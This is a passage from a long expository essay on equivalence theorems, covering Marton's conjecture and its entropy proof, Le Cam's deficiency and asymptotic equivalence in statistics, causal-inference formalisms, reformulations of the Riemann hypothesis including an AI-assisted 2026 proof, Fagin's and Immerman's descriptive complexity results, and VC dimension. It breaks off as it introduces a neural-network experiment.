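*An equivalence between inverse sumset theorems and inverse conjectures* (Green and Tao, 2009) and *Equivalence of polynomial conjectures in additive combinatorics* (Lovett, 2010) independently proved that the two polynomial conjectures are equivalent. To derive Marton's conjecture from the other one, Lovett used Ruzsa's reformulation of it. Under this reformulation, if f maps n-bit strings to m-bit strings and f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y) takes at most K values, then f would be a linear map plus an error whose number of values is polynomial in K.

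1. Define F(x, z) as the dot product of f(x) and z. If f were linear, F would be quadratic. Under the weaker assumption on f, its U³ norm is at least K^(−7/8).
2. Apply the polynomial inverse theorem. If its exponent is c, it gives a quadratic polynomial that agrees with F with an advantage of about K^(−7c/8).
3. The terms of this polynomial that mix x and z define a linear map ℓ. Up to a fixed shift, f equals ℓ on a fraction of at least about K^(−3.5c − 1) of all inputs.
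4. A covering argument then shows that f − ℓ takes at most about K^(3.5c + 3) values in total.

The other direction is easier. In Alex Samorodnitsky's proof of the inverse theorem, only the step that applies Ruzsa's theorem loses more than a polynomial factor, so replacing Ruzsa's bound with Marton's makes the theorem's bound polynomial.

Gowers, Green and colleagues (2023) proved Marton's conjecture with C = 12 in *On a conjecture of Marton*, and the polynomial inverse theorem followed immediately. As with the solutions in the previous section, only one direction of the equivalence was needed, and here it was the easy one. The harder direction, which was the main novelty of the 2009 and 2010 papers, had shown that any proof of the polynomial inverse theorem would also prove Marton's conjecture. This probably helped people judge how difficult the inverse theorem would be.

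### The entropy version

The proof relied on a different equivalence, which Green, Manners and Tao had proved earlier in 2023. It replaces sets with random variables and sizes with entropy, which for a uniform choice from N possibilities is log N. The distance between two variables X and Y is the entropy of the sum of independent copies, minus the average of their own entropies. If both are uniform on a set A with |A + A| ≤ K|A|, this distance is at most log K. It is zero exactly when both are uniform on translates of the same subspace. Taking logarithms turns powers of K into multiples of log K, so the polynomial bound becomes linear in the distance. For any X and Y, there is a subspace such that the distances from X and from Y to the uniform distribution on it add up to at most 11 times the distance between X and Y.

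Gowers and colleagues choose a pair of random variables that minimizes the distance between them plus a small penalty for moving away from the original pair. They then show that any pair at a positive distance can be improved, so the minimizing pair must be at distance zero, which gives a subspace. The candidates for a better pair are sums of independent copies, and single copies conditioned on the value of such a sum. An exact identity shows that the two kinds of candidate can't both be worse than the pair being improved.

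If neither kind gives enough improvement, the identity implies that three sums T₁, T₂ and T₃, which satisfy T₁ + T₂ + T₃ = 0, are almost pairwise independent once the overall total is fixed. If the independence were exact, the distance between T₁ and T₂ would be the entropy of T₃ minus the average entropy of T₁ and T₂, and similarly for the other pairs. The entropies would then cancel when the three distances are added, and since no distance is negative, all three would be zero. The rest of the proof deals with approximate independence.

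Within three weeks, and before the paper went to a journal, volunteers wrote out the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Translating the entropy result into one about sets has a small loss, which adds 1 to the exponent C. Liao (2024), in *Improved Exponent for Marton's Conjecture in F₂ⁿ*, reduced the entropy constant from 11 to 10, which gives C = 11 for sets. Liao reached C = 9, apparently still the best exponent known, by adapting the argument to produce a covering directly. For K = 10, the direct route reduces the bound on the number of translates from 2 × 10¹¹ to 2 × 10⁹.

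The 2023 proof also doesn't readily give an efficient procedure for finding the subspace, so it didn't improve an existing algorithm for finding quadratic structure in functions, as *An algorithmic Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa theorem* (2026) notes. In September 2026, *Marton's conjecture in polynomial time* (2026) gave a randomized algorithm that draws random members of A, tests whether chosen strings belong to A, and outputs a suitable subspace. Its running time is polynomial in both n and K, whereas the earlier dependence on K was exponential.

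Gowers and colleagues could not adapt their argument to a closely related problem, the polynomial Bogolyubov conjecture. It states that if A contains a fraction α of all n-bit strings, the sums of four members of A include a whole subspace of codimension of order log(2/α). The codimension is n minus the dimension, so a small codimension means a large subspace. The conjecture would imply Marton's conjecture, but nobody has proved the converse. Tom Sanders proved a bound of order log(2/α)⁴ in 2012, and *Improved Almost-Periodicity Bounds and the Bogolyubov–Ruzsa Lemma* (Fei, November 2026) lowered the power from four to three.

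## Equivalence theorems in statistics that changed theory more than practice

In the 1960s, Lucien Le Cam introduced a general way to measure what is lost in translating one model of data into another. This led to two equivalence theorems in 1996. Theorists have extended them many times, but they have had little visible effect on data analysis. Causal inference also has two nearly equivalent formalisms, and most researchers there have kept the one they started with.

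### Imitating one experiment with data from another

A statistical experiment, in Le Cam's sense, is a family of probability distributions, one for each possible value θ of an unknown quantity. Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models*, borrows an example from a textbook by Le Cam and Yang. A physicist who wants to know the half-life of carbon-14 can count the decays in two hours, or wait for a million decays and record how long they took. θ is the same in both experiments, but the first produces a whole number and the second a length of time.

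In the early 1950s David Blackwell called one experiment more informative than another if the first allows decisions at least as good in every decision problem. Most pairs of experiments are incomparable by this standard, so Le Cam asked how closely one experiment can approximate another. In *Computationally efficient reductions between some statistical models*, Lou, Bresler and Pananjady (2024) count fewer than five families of explicit procedures in the older literature that turn one experiment exactly into another.

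The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Let K be a randomized procedure that turns a result of experiment E into a result of the kind that experiment F produces, without knowing θ. The deficiency of E relative to F is the worst-case error of the best such procedure:

δ(E, F) = min over K of max over θ of ‖K(E_θ) − F_θ‖,

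where E_θ and F_θ are the distributions of the results when the unknown is θ, and the bars stand for total variation distance. (In infinite families, an infimum and a supremum replace the minimum and maximum.) The Le Cam distance is the larger of δ(E, F) and δ(F, E).

Suppose test A is positive for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, while test B is positive for 60% of sick patients and never for healthy ones. The best way to imitate B with A is to keep all of A's negative results and each positive result with probability 0.6. Sick patients then test positive 54% of the time instead of 60%, and healthy patients 6% of the time instead of never, so the deficiency is 0.06. The best way to imitate A with B is to change 2/7 of B's negative results to positive. The positive rates are then 71.4% and 28.6% instead of 90% and 10%, so the deficiency is about 0.186. Neither test is more informative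 in Blackwell's sense, because A misses fewer cases but only B's positive results are conclusive.

Le Cam proved that deficiency also measures how much worse decisions can be with data from E than with data from F. Suppose each decision carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and call the expected penalty the risk. Then δ(E, F) is at most ε exactly when every decision rule for F has a counterpart for E whose risk is at most ε higher, whatever θ is. It is easy to show that low deficiency guarantees such a counterpart. Someone with data from E can apply K and then use the rule for F. Because penalties lie between 0 and 1, this raises the risk by no more than the total variation distance between the distribution K produces and the one in F. A clinic that replaces test B with test A can therefore keep its risk no more than 0.06 above the old level in any such decision problem. *Complementary Information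 Sources* (2026) applies the same idea in economics, to questions such as how much a firm could lose by switching data providers.

### Regression and a signal in white noise

In nonparametric regression, a statistician estimates an unknown function f on the interval from 0 to 1 without assuming a formula for it. The data are n noisy values Yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + σεᵢ at evenly spaced points xᵢ, where the εᵢ are independent standard normal errors. In the white-noise model, the statistician instead sees an entire continuous path Z, which follows

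dZ_t = f(t) dt + (σ/√n) dB_t,

where B is Brownian motion. Real data usually resemble the regression model, but proofs are often easier in the white-noise model, which has no gaps between observations. Theorists had often solved the same problem once in each. For example, Pinsker studied the estimation of a whole function in white noise in 1980, and Nussbaum and Speckman each studied it for regression in 1985.

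Reiss (2008), in *Asymptotic equivalence for nonparametric regression with multivariate and random design*, writes that it was "common wisdom" that the nonparametric regression and white noise models behave alike in large samples. Brown and Low (1996), in *Asymptotic equivalence of nonparametric regression and white noise*, gave the first proof. They showed that the Le Cam distance between the two models tends to zero as the sample size n grows if the possible functions are uniformly bounded and satisfy |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ B|x − y|^α for fixed B and α > ½. Smaller values of α allow rougher functions.

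When σ is constant, the proof has three steps:

1. Divide the interval into n equal parts and replace f by a step function fₙ that equals f(xᵢ) on the ith part.
2. Compare the white-noise paths for f and fₙ. Their total variation distance depends only on D² = n∫(f − fₙ)²/σ², which is at most B²n^(1−2α)/((2α + 1)σ²). This bound tends to zero when α > ½.
3. Record how much the path for fₙ changes over each part. These n changes contain all the information about fₙ, and after multiplication by n they have exactly the distribution of the regression data.

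The argument also gives a bound for any sample size. With B = σ = 1 and α = 1, the models are within 0.0073 of each other at n = 1,000. With α = 0.6, the bound at n = 1,000 is 0.134, and increasing n to a million only reduces it to 0.068.

Brown and Low also showed that the equivalence fails at α = ½. Let σ = 1, and let f(t) be the square root of the distance from t to the nearest observation point. This function is zero at every observation point, so the regression data have the same distribution under f as under the zero function. But the integral of f is about 0.47/√n. In the white-noise model, the endpoint of the path estimates this integral with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the estimate's means under the two functions differ by about 0.47 standard deviations however large n becomes.

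Brown and Low note that even here the two models have the same asymptotic minimax risk (the best achievable worst-case risk) for some common tasks, such as estimating f at a single point. So two models that aren't equivalent for every decision problem may not differ on the problem someone cares about.

Nussbaum (1996), in *Asymptotic equivalence of density estimation and Gaussian white noise*, proved a similar theorem for density estimation, where the data are n independent draws from an unknown density f. If α > ½ and the densities stay above a fixed positive level, this model is asymptotically equivalent to white noise with signal √f and variance 1/(4n).

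Taking square roots of the counts makes the noise level uniform. If an interval should contain 400 observations on average, the actual count has a standard deviation of about 20, and if it should contain 100, the standard deviation is about 10. The square roots of both counts have a standard deviation of about ½. Nussbaum and Klemelä (1998), in *Constructive asymptotic equivalence of density estimation and Gaussian white noise*, used this in a procedure that takes square roots of the normalized frequencies in certain intervals, adds a small random distortion, and treats the results as regression data. Equivalence again depends on the smoothness condition, since Brown and Zhang (1998), in *Asymptotic nonequivalence of nonparametric experiments when the smoothness index is ½*, showed that no two of the density, regression and white-noise models are equivalent at α = ½.

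### Moving a risk bound

A lower bound on the risk of estimating f(½) in the white-noise model shows how the transfer works. Let n = 1,000 and B = σ = α = 1, and let f be either the zero function or a triangular bump at ½ with height h and slopes of 1 and −1. For these two functions, D² = 2nh³/3, which equals 1 when h is about 0.114. The total variation distance between the two paths is then 0.383.

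No estimate can be within h/2, about 0.057, of both possible values of f(½). An estimator's probabilities of missing by at least that much under the two functions therefore sum to at least 1 − 0.383 = 0.617, so one of them is at least 0.308. If the penalty is 1 for such a miss and 0 otherwise, the risk is the probability of a miss. If a regression estimator always had a risk below 0.301, the equivalence would give a white-noise estimator with a risk below 0.301 + 0.0073, which is impossible. Every regression estimator therefore has at least a 30% chance of missing by 0.057 or more for some permitted f.

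Repeating the calculation for other values of n shows that the unavoidable error shrinks like n^(−1/3), or n^(−α/(2α+1)) for general α. This bound would be almost as easy to prove directly for regression. The equivalence saves more work with harder results, such as exact asymptotic risks and estimators that adapt to an unknown degree of smoothness. But the equivalence covers only bounded penalties, so a result about squared error, which is unbounded, needs an additional argument.

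### What the theorems changed

Transferring an estimator is less convenient than transferring a bound. To use a white-noise estimator on regression data, a statistician must fill in the path between observations with simulated noise. Brown and Low called their recipe "not entirely felicitous" because it makes a deterministic estimator random and can involve averages that are hard to evaluate. They offered two partial remedies. If the penalty is convex, averaging over the simulated noise gives an estimator that is at least as good. For linear estimators, straight lines joining the cumulative sums of the data can replace the simulated noise.

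Theorists have found the approach productive. Mariucci lists equivalence theorems for diffusions, time series, volatility estimation and other models. *Asymptotic equivalence theory for nonparametric regression with random design* (Brown, Cai and colleagues, 2002) constructs explicit mappings for data observed at random points. *On statistical Calderón problems* (2019) uses the Le Cam distance to relate noise models for recovering a body's internal conductivity from measurements on its surface. Recent extensions include *Asymptotic equivalence of non-parametric regression with spherical regressors and Gaussian white noise* (2025) and *Asymptotic equivalence for nonparametric additive regression* (2026), whose smoothness condition has a threshold of (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. *Asymptotic efficiency of tests for quantum statistical models* (2026) credits such theorems with providing a "unified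 framework" for optimal rates and procedures, and describes a quantum counterpart.

In *Some thoughts on Le Cam's statistical decision theory*, Pollard (2011) thought Le Cam's work had long had an unfair reputation for dealing only with "abstract and abstruse problems". Pollard admitted skipping the relevant sections on the first few readings for that reason. Pollard credited the 1996 papers with confirming that Le Cam had found the mechanism behind the similarities between these models.

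Lou and colleagues, however, write that people have used asymptotic equivalence mainly to analyse natural estimators, and that its reductions work only when there are enough data to estimate the parameter anyway. This is probably much of the reason equivalence has had little effect on practice. Someone with regression data already has good regression methods, and a proof that the white noise model would give the same risk is no reason to change them.

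Deficiency is also hard to compute. When θ and the results have finitely many possible values, linear programming can find the best K, but Mariucci notes that explicit calculations are rare in general. A small deficiency also doesn't guarantee a usable procedure. Lou and colleagues describe two experiments that are close in Le Cam distance, but no polynomial-time procedure can convert one into the other if standard computational hardness conjectures are true. *Le Cam Distortion* (2025), which applies deficiency to transfer learning, searches only a restricted family of procedures and replaces total variation with a quantity that is easier to estimate. Its empirical guarantees therefore depend on how good both substitutes are.

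More recent work requires an efficient K from the start. Lou and colleagues construct such procedures for several kinds of noise. They can, for example, turn the output of a privacy mechanism that adds Laplace noise into something close to the output of one that adds Gaussian noise, without access to the original data. An efficient K also shows that if estimating θ is computationally hard in the source model, it must be hard in the target model too, since otherwise one could convert the data and solve the problem there. *Efficient reductions from a Gaussian source with applications to statistical-computational tradeoffs* (2025) settles several open questions about hardness this way. Because these procedures work in only one direction, Le Cam's measure of imitation has been more useful here than equivalence.

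### Potential outcomes and structural models

In causal inference, the potential-outcomes framework associated with Donald Rubin starts with two outcomes for each person, Y(1) with a treatment and Y(0) without it. The treatment's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both outcomes. Judea Pearl's structural causal models start with equations, each of which determines a variable from other variables and unobserved background factors. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant. A graph summarizes the model by drawing arrows into each variable from the other variables in its equation.

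Every structural model whose equations always have a unique solution yields potential outcomes: one sets the treatment to 1 or 0 and solves for Y. For the converse, the potential outcomes must follow certain rules. David Galles and Pearl studied these axiomatically in 1998, and Joseph Halpern extended the work in 2000. The main ones are:

- **Effectiveness:** setting X to x makes X equal to x.
- **Composition:** if Y would have the value y anyway, forcing it to be y changes nothing else.
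- **Reversibility:** if setting Z to z makes Y equal to y, and setting Y to y makes Z equal to z, then Y equals y when neither is set.

In *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, Ibeling and Icard (2023) use these results to state exactly when the frameworks agree. A collection of potential outcomes comes from a structural model if and only if one can fill in all the missing outcomes without breaking the rules.

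Composition can fail when a variable omits relevant detail, even though the rule sounds undeniable. Suppose someone takes 300 mg of aspirin and recovers, but would not have recovered on the 600 mg that an experimenter would have given. In a model that records only whether the person took aspirin, this person took it and recovered, but would not have recovered if made to take it. Ibeling and Icard prove that every failure of the rules can be explained in a similar way, because any potential-outcomes model that satisfies effectiveness is a coarser description of some model that a structural model can represent.

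This comparison also exposed an assumption in a well-known result about experiments where not everyone follows their assignment. Suppose assigning people to a treatment raises the share who take it by 40 percentage points and the share who recover by 10 points. Under certain assumptions, the average effect on compliers, who take the treatment exactly when assigned to it, is 10/40, or 25 points. These assumptions include monotonicity (nobody does the opposite of their assignment) and exclusion (once the treatment is fixed, the assignment has no effect on the outcome).

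Ibeling and Icard show that these two assumptions are not enough. They construct a family of models that satisfy both and agree on every quantity an experiment can measure. The ratio is ½ in every model, but the true effect on compliers is ½ + ε, where ε ranges from 0 to ¼. The missing assumption is that fixing only the treatment gives the same outcome as fixing both the treatment and the assignment. Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Rubin introduced this as a matter of notation in 1996. In a structural model, it follows from exclusion and composition.

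### Why both frameworks survived

Pearl has written of structural models and potential outcomes that "a theorem in one is a theorem in the other". He still regards structural models as the deeper mathematical objects, from which potential outcomes can be derived. He also argues that graphs make causal assumptions clearer, so on his account people who avoid them give up a useful tool. Keith Markus objected that such claims of equivalence build the limits of structural models into the comparison and leave out whatever doesn't translate.

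Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, explains why economists prefer potential outcomes by asking which questions each framework answers well, and argues that this framework offers better guidance for applied work. For example, Ibeling and Icard point out that no graph with an arrow from assignment to treatment implies monotonicity, so an economist who relies on that assumption must add it separately. Many users of potential outcomes also consider only causes that someone could in principle manipulate, whereas structural models usually allow interventions on every variable. Translating between the formalisms doesn't settle that disagreement.

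In 2013 Thomas Richardson and James Robins combined the two formalisms in single-world intervention graphs, which split each treatment variable into two nodes. One node represents the treatment a person would naturally take and keeps the incoming arrows, while the other represents the treatment the experimenter imposes and keeps the outgoing ones. Variables affected by the treatment become potential outcomes. A reader can then check on the graph whether people's natural choice of treatment is independent of their potential outcomes, an assumption that potential-outcome notation states only in symbols. These graphs also avoid some of the more controversial assumptions of structural models. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, recommend using potential outcomes, structural equations and graphs together.

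There is a good argument for keeping several formalisms even when they are fully equivalent. In his 1965 Nobel lecture, Feynman said theories with identical predictions are "not psychologically identical" to someone trying to go beyond them, because they suggest different modifications. He thought physics students should, as a group, learn several formulations. His own reformulation of quantum electrodynamics let him do in an evening a more general version of a calculation that had taken another physicist six months. But he also somewhat regretted how much effort had gone into re-expressing known physics, and he had not removed the theory's infinities, which was his original aim.

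Causal inference fits Feynman's description fairly well. Economists and statisticians working with potential outcomes identified the effect on compliers, who are defined by how they would respond to either assignment. Pearl's graphs led to the do-calculus, a set of rules for deriving the effects of interventions from observational data. Each result is easier to think of in the framework that produced it, and it isn't obvious that a proof of equivalence in 1990 would have led anyone to either.

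## Reformulations that left the problem where it was

Brown and Low's theorem at least saved statisticians from solving the same problem twice. Other equivalences were meant to settle a particular question and did not. Mathematicians have found more than a hundred statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, but most are just as hard to prove. Descriptive complexity turned P versus NP into a question about logic, where nobody had stronger tools. VC dimension exactly characterizes which classes are learnable in the worst case, but it doesn't explain why large neural networks work.

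### More than a hundred equivalents

The Riemann zeta function is ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for complex numbers s with real part above 1, and a standard method extends it to every other s except 1. Its "non-trivial" zeros all have real parts between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that they all lie on the "critical line", where the real part is ½. The zeros determine how far the primes deviate from their average distribution. If this conjecture is true, the usual estimate for the number of primes below x is wrong by at most about √x ln x.

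Alain Connes, who posed the embedding problem, surveys the attempts to prove it. Connes (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a catalogue by Kevin Broughan of over 100 equivalent statements, about matters as different as matrices, probability and dynamical systems. Some are strikingly elementary. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let γ ≈ 0.5772 be Euler's constant. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the hypothesis is true exactly when

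σ(n) ≤ e^γ n ln ln n

for every n above 5,040. The number 5,040 is 2⁴ × 3² × 5 × 7, so σ(5,040) = 31 × 13 × 6 × 8 = 19,344. The right-hand side is about 19,237, so the inequality fails. Doubling n changes the factor 31 to 63 and gives σ(10,080) = 39,312, which is safely below the bound. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias found a version with no exceptions, σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln Hₙ, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

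| n | σ(n) | Robin's bound | Lagarias's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,040 | 19,344 | 19,237 | 19,836 |
| 10,080 | 39,312 | 39,878 | 40,980 |

Anyone can check these inequalities for a given n, but proving them for all n is as hard as the original problem. The numbers that come closest to violating Robin's inequality are divisible by every prime up to some x. For such a number, σ(n)/n is close to the product of p/(p − 1) over those primes, which is about e^γ ln x, and ln n is close to the sum of ln p over the same primes, which is about x. With these two estimates, the two sides of the inequality are equal. Which side is larger depends on much smaller terms, and bounding those terms requires knowing how far the primes deviate from their average distribution, which is what the Riemann hypothesis is about.

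Another equivalent uses the n × n matrix that has a 1 in row i, column j when j = 1 or i divides j, and a 0 elsewhere. The hypothesis is true exactly when the determinant grows no faster than n^(½+ε) for every ε > 0. The determinant is the number of whole numbers from 1 to n that are products of an even number of different primes, minus the number that are products of an odd number of different primes. For n = 3 it is 1 − 2 = −1, since 1 has no prime factors and 2 and 3 have one each. J. E. Littlewood had already shown in 1912 that the hypothesis is equivalent to the same bound on this difference, so the matrix restates a known equivalent in terms of linear algebra. Connes calls such statements "alluring but treacherous" and compares them to a black hole that draws in people trying to solve the problem.

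Two other equivalents connect the Riemann hypothesis to well-developed parts of analysis, but neither has led to a proof. Bertil Nyman and Arne Beurling showed in the 1950s that the hypothesis is true exactly when certain combinations of fractional-part functions can approximate a constant function arbitrarily well. Xian-Jin Li showed in 1997 that it is true exactly when every number in a certain infinite list, computed from the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, is non-negative.

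An equivalent statement can also replace a yes-or-no question with a bound that people can gradually improve. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the de Bruijn–Newman constant, Λ, is at most 0. Nicolaas de Bruijn showed in 1950 that Λ is at most ½, and by 2021 others had lowered the bound to 0.2. *Λ ≤ 0.1787854* (Gomila, August 2026) lowered it again, using more than three million machine-checked certificates. In 76 years, the bound had fallen by less than two thirds. One of Gomila's checks also relies on earlier computations that verified the hypothesis for zeros up to a certain height, so some of the progress on the constant came from studying the zeta function directly.

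André Weil's positivity criterion was more fruitful. Weil showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the positivity of certain quadratic forms, each involving only finitely many primes. Connes minimized one of these forms using only the primes below 13 and obtained approximations to the first 50 zeros, with errors between about 10⁻⁵⁵ and 10⁻³. The approximations provably lie on the critical line, but Connes had no proof that they converge to the true zeros as one adds more primes.

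Weil's form also contributed to a partial result in 2026, when an internal version of Anthropic's AI model Claude represented the form by finite matrices and proved that more than 67.25% of the zeros are on the critical line and not repeated. The previous record was about 40.8%. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, then gave a shorter proof that replaced the whole matrix framework with an inequality about Hilbert space and an application of Hugh Montgomery's theorem on the spacing of zeros. Weil's form therefore probably helped Claude find the result without being essential to it.

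### The proof of November 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which excludes zeros to the right of some fixed vertical line with real part below 1. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but it connected existing ones. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the statement and proof were correct. Within five days Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records successful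 checks of both versions.

Alpöge says the argument descends from Sergei Stepanov's method for curves over finite fields. In the 1940s Weil proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for these curves, which limits how many points a curve can have. Around 1969 Stepanov found a more elementary proof for some curves. He constructed a non-zero function that vanishes to order m at every point of the curve. If the function has degree D, it has at most D zeros counted with multiplicity, so the curve has at most D/m points.

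Stepanov's method has no direct translation to the ordinary primes, because it relies on differentiating a polynomial to find the multiplicity of a zero, meaning how many times the polynomial vanishes there, and whole numbers cannot be differentiated. The method helped Alpöge and Claude as an analogy rather than through an equivalence. They used theta lifts to imitate multiplicity. Automorphic forms are functions with a very large group of symmetries, and a theta lift turns an automorphic form for one group into one for another. To study primes up to x, the proof chains together about √x lifts.

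The last part of the proof is much closer to classical number theory. A simplified version goes as follows:

1. For each prime power q = pᵏ up to y, take (y/q − 1) ln p. Add these up, subtract y ln y and add (1 + γ)y. Call the result G(y). For example, G(10) is about 1.861.
2. Express G(y) through the zeros. It equals ln 2π plus a term y^ρ/(ρ(1 − ρ)) for each non-trivial zero ρ, and a small remainder. If every ρ has real part ½, these terms add up to at most about 0.046√y in absolute value. At y = 10 this allows a difference of 0.146 from ln 2π ≈ 1.838, and the actual difference is 0.023. A zero with real part 0.6 would contribute an oscillation whose size grows like y^0.6.
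3. Show that G(y) ≤ y^θ for all large y, where θ is slightly above ½. This is the hard step.
4. The function y^θ − G(y) is now non-negative for large y. A Mellin transform, which is a kind of integral, turns it into a function of a complex variable s. By a theorem of Edmund Landau, the transform of such a function must have a singularity on the real axis at least as far right as any other. But a zero with real part above θ would create a singularity away from the real axis, further right than any on it. So no such zero exists.
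5. Since θ can be arbitrarily close to ½, no zero has real part above ½. Riemann's functional equation pairs every zero of real part β with one of real part 1 − β, so no zero has real part below ½ either.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online map of the full proof, shows that step 3 uses a weaker estimate, which covers positive combinations of such sums, and only for x in certain windows from Y to Y^(3/2), where Y can be arbitrarily large. High derivatives of the transform then detect any zero to the right of the critical line. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026), which extends the method, does use Landau's theorem. According to its abstract, the one-sided estimate comes from bounding, from above and below, a determinant built from theta lifts. The main terms of the two bounds agree,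 and comparing what remains gives the estimate for the primes.

In one sense, the simplified proof uses an equivalent of the hypothesis, but one that comes directly from the relation between primes and zeros that Riemann discovered in 1859. Number theorists have used such relations ever since. If the hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of ln 2π. Conversely, if the bound in step 3 holds for every θ > ½, the hypothesis is true. The published outlines go from the prime sum to the zeros without Robin's inequality, Lagarias's version, Li's numbers or the Nyman–Beurling approximations. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) shortens the analytic part further, but that part still consists of a one-sided average over primes and a Mellin transform.

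Weil's criterion may have had a role in the search. Alpöge recalls using a determinant in early October to show that a quantity, apparently Weil's, was never negative, and settling on the prime sum on 20 October. Even if it did have a role, the criterion didn't supply the chains of theta lifts, which made the hard estimate possible. In March 2026 Terence Tao had expected a proof to require either new mathematics or a link between fields that nobody had connected before. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. The number theorist Persiflage (2026) writes in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that the work on RH can now begin, and mathematicians are still working out why the argument succeeds.

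### A translation into logic

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that it is larger than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. In 1974 Ronald Fagin characterized NP without mentioning computers or time, by proving that a property of finite graphs is in NP exactly when some sentence of existential second-order logic expresses it. Such a sentence asserts that certain sets or relations exist and describes them with a first-order formula, whose quantifiers range only over vertices. For example, a graph is 3-colourable if there are sets R, G and B such that every vertex is in one of them and no edge joins two vertices in the same set.

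Given the proposed sets and relations, a computer can check such a sentence in polynomial time by testing the first-order formula on every combination of vertices. For the other direction of his proof, Fagin encoded a whole computation in a sentence. If a checking procedure takes nᵏ steps on a graph with n vertices, its history fits into a table with nᵏ rows and nᵏ columns. Lists of k vertices can label the rows and columns, so relations on 2k vertices can describe the table. The sentence is true exactly when there is an ordering of the vertices and a table that starts with the input, follows the machine's rules from each row to the next, and ends in acceptance.

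In 1982 Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi independently proved a matching theorem for P. On graphs with ordered vertices, the properties in P are exactly those expressible in first-order logic with a "least fixed point" operator, which allows recursive definitions. For example, y is reachable from x if y = x or y is reachable from some neighbour of x. First-order logic alone cannot express reachability. P and NP are therefore different exactly when some existential second-order sentence has no equivalent in fixed-point logic on ordered graphs.

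This looked promising because logicians already had a way to prove that a logic cannot express a property. In an Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game, one player picks a vertex in either of two graphs, and the other answers with a vertex in the other graph, trying to keep the chosen vertices related in the same way. If the second player can survive q rounds, no first-order sentence with quantifiers nested at most q deep distinguishes the graphs. On two graphs without edges, one with q vertices and the other with q + 1, the second player survives q rounds by answering each new vertex with a new vertex. Since this works for every q, no first-order sentence can express that a graph has an even number of vertices.

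In 1975 Fagin used a game of this kind to prove a restricted version of the result people wanted. He considered existential second-order sentences that can assert the existence of sets but not of other relations. Such a sentence can express that a graph is disconnected by asserting that there is a set, containing some but not all of the vertices, that no edge leaves. Fagin proved that no such sentence can express that a graph is connected.

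Variants of the game also apply to fixed-point logic, but they don't help when the graphs are ordered. With an ordering, a formula can pick out the first vertex, the second and so on while reusing a few variables, and so can describe the whole graph. The first player therefore wins on any two different ordered graphs. Without the ordering the games work well, but fixed-point logic no longer captures P, since it can't even express that the number of vertices is even. Logicians' main tool thus fails in the setting where the Immerman–Vardi theorem applies, and P versus NP is still open. Weaver's version of the Kadison–Singer problem, by contrast, eventually reached people who already had nearly the right method.

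Descriptive complexity did help solve another problem. NL contains the problems that a machine can solve with guesses and memory proportional to log n, where n is the size of the input. Reachability in a directed graph is one, because the machine can guess a path one step at a time and remember only the current vertex. It is much less obvious how a machine with so little memory could confirm that no path exists. In 1987 Immerman, who was studying logics with an operator for reachability, proved that it can do so by counting the reachable vertices, and therefore that NL = coNL.

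Suppose the machine has established that exactly five vertices are within three steps of the start, and must now confirm that v is not within four. For each vertex in turn, it tries to guess a path of at most three steps from the start. Whenever it succeeds, it checks that the vertex it reached isn't v and has no edge to v. If it has succeeded five times by the end, it has found every vertex within three steps, so v is not within four. If it has succeeded fewer times, its guesses missed at least one vertex and it gives no answer. Repeating the procedure for every v gives the number of vertices within four steps, and so on. The machine never needs to store a list of the reachable vertices, only their number.

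Róbert Szelepcsényi found the same argument independently while working on formal languages, so the logical formalism was not the only way to reach it.

The connection with databases was more lasting. The core of SQL, the standard language for querying databases, is essentially first-order logic in a different notation. A query in this core can find the cities reachable with at most two changes of plane, but not those reachable with any number of changes. Vardi's 1982 paper was about query languages, and the Immerman–Vardi theorem shows that adding recursion makes it possible to express this query and every other polynomial-time query on an ordered database. The SQL standard added recursive queries in 1999. Fagin's theorem also led Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis to define a class of optimization problems by the form of the logical sentences that describe them. This class became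 important in the study of approximation algorithms.

### VC dimension and random labels

A class of rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, is finite. This equivalence, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970, settled what learnability means in the PAC model. The same theory shows that, for a class of VC dimension d and m training examples, the gap between training error and error on new inputs is, with high probability, at most of order √(d/m), whatever the distribution of the data. People hoped that bounds like this would explain why neural networks do well on new inputs.

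Large networks were an awkward case from the start, because their VC dimension is usually at least of the same order as their number of weights, which often exceeds the number of training examples. An experiment by Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio, Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Oriol Vinyals, which they presented in 2017, made the problem much harder to ignore. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten categories. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, gave these results:

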